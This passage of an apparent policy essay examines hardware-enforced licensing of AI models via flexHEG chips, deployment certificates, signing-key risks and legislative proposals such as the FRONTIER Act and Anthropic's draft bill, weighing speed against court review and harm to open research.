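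Hardware can enforce a licence for a specific model only if it can identify that model. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only specific weights or approved workloads, but gives no design for this. If the chip identified weights by digest, a list of banned models would miss altered copies. Allowing only approved digests would be much stronger, but every fine-tune and quantized copy would then need official approval.

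FlexHEG could also control a model by encrypting its weights before they leave the device that trained it, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. Those devices could then require particular safeguards. Key brokers that check remote attestation already do something similar. Both methods work only for weights that the developer has kept secret.

A simpler option would be a deployment certificate, a short signed file in which a regulator approves one model's digest for stated uses until a stated date. To suspend the model, the regulator could let the certificate expire or revoke it sooner through a catalogue. Cloud companies could check certificates before loading models, and wouldn't need new chips to do so. Petrie and Aarne accept that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but see flexHEG as more useful between countries that don't trust the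 same intermediary. A certificate wouldn't stop someone who owned the server from ignoring the rule.

### How much hardware would a rule cover?

The main argument for hardware enforcement is that it could work where punishment doesn't. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist groups, which may not fear penalties, and powerful states, which may be able to resist them. An off-switch could also stop stolen chips whose location is unknown, since their permission to run would expire without anyone sending them a signal.

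Hardware enforcement would not immediately cover existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need 1 to 4 years to add flexHEG to their leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If the makers began in December 2026, the changeover would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. New firmware or added components could cover some chips sooner, but with weaker security or more dependence on a trusted supply chain.

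Even then, the old chips could run models. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but a small group can run a quantized copy of a published model on a few. Petrie aimed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That goal is sensible for controlling large training runs but gives little assurance against one person with one unlocked chip. Hardware rules therefore seem better suited to controlling who may train a powerful model than to recalling one whose weights are already public.

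### Who would control the list?

A mandatory list would give whoever controlled it power over companies and their critics. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives only one political party early access to a new model, or who blocks a company's release while approving a rival in which his family has invested. The think tank accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it supports a temporary power to restrict models if the law requires disclosure and allows court review.

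Leaving the decision to developers is an equally serious problem, because they profit from releasing their models. In September, a coalition urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition argued that AI companies can't be trusted to write the rules that protect the public.

Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act sets almost the same thresholds, but it lets the Secretary act first and has a judge review the decision later. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company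 said it would revise its draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Letting the Secretary act first is faster, which matters if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. But the July text gives a wrongly blocked developer little early protection. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days but wouldn't have to publish the provisional order. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar block could begin and end before the developer could challenge the evidence in court. A better compromise would let a judge review a provisional order within a few days while it stayed in force.

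An independent regulator is another possible safeguard. In 2023, a Senate framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office proposed that such a body license and audit developers of advanced models. Its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and whether a president could dismiss them.

Hardware enforcement makes abuse of licensing more dangerous, because a chip stops when its licence runs out, even if a court is still considering the case. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve licences, but no threshold protects fully against both wrongful shutdowns and wrongful permission. If k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. When four of five must sign, two refusals are enough. When only two of five must sign, stopping the chips takes four refusals, but two parties can keep a dangerous project running.

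The signing keys are also a single point of failure. Someone who stole a key could license any chip that accepts it, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable those chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Both would limit the damage, but the owner couldn't simply replace the matching public key after a theft, because it is part of the chip's circuit. A long network failure could also stop chips, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days and a way to deliver new ones by hand.

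A rule that allowed only approved weights would probably hurt open research most. Researchers often make many small changes to a model to learn how it works or find its faults, and each version would need approval. They might have to seek that approval from the government whose preferred model they were criticising. Supporters can reply that the rules could exempt small projects. The July FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring licences only for computations above some threshold.

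Exemptions like these would protect most academic work, but a threshold on computing power wouldn't stop somebody from running a small copy of a dangerous model. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that copy would bring ordinary researchers back under the rule. Petrie and colleagues also describe giving another country irrevocable access to a model on flexHEG devices. That would protect users from a government that later wanted to cut them off, but nobody could withdraw the model if somebody found a backdoor in it.
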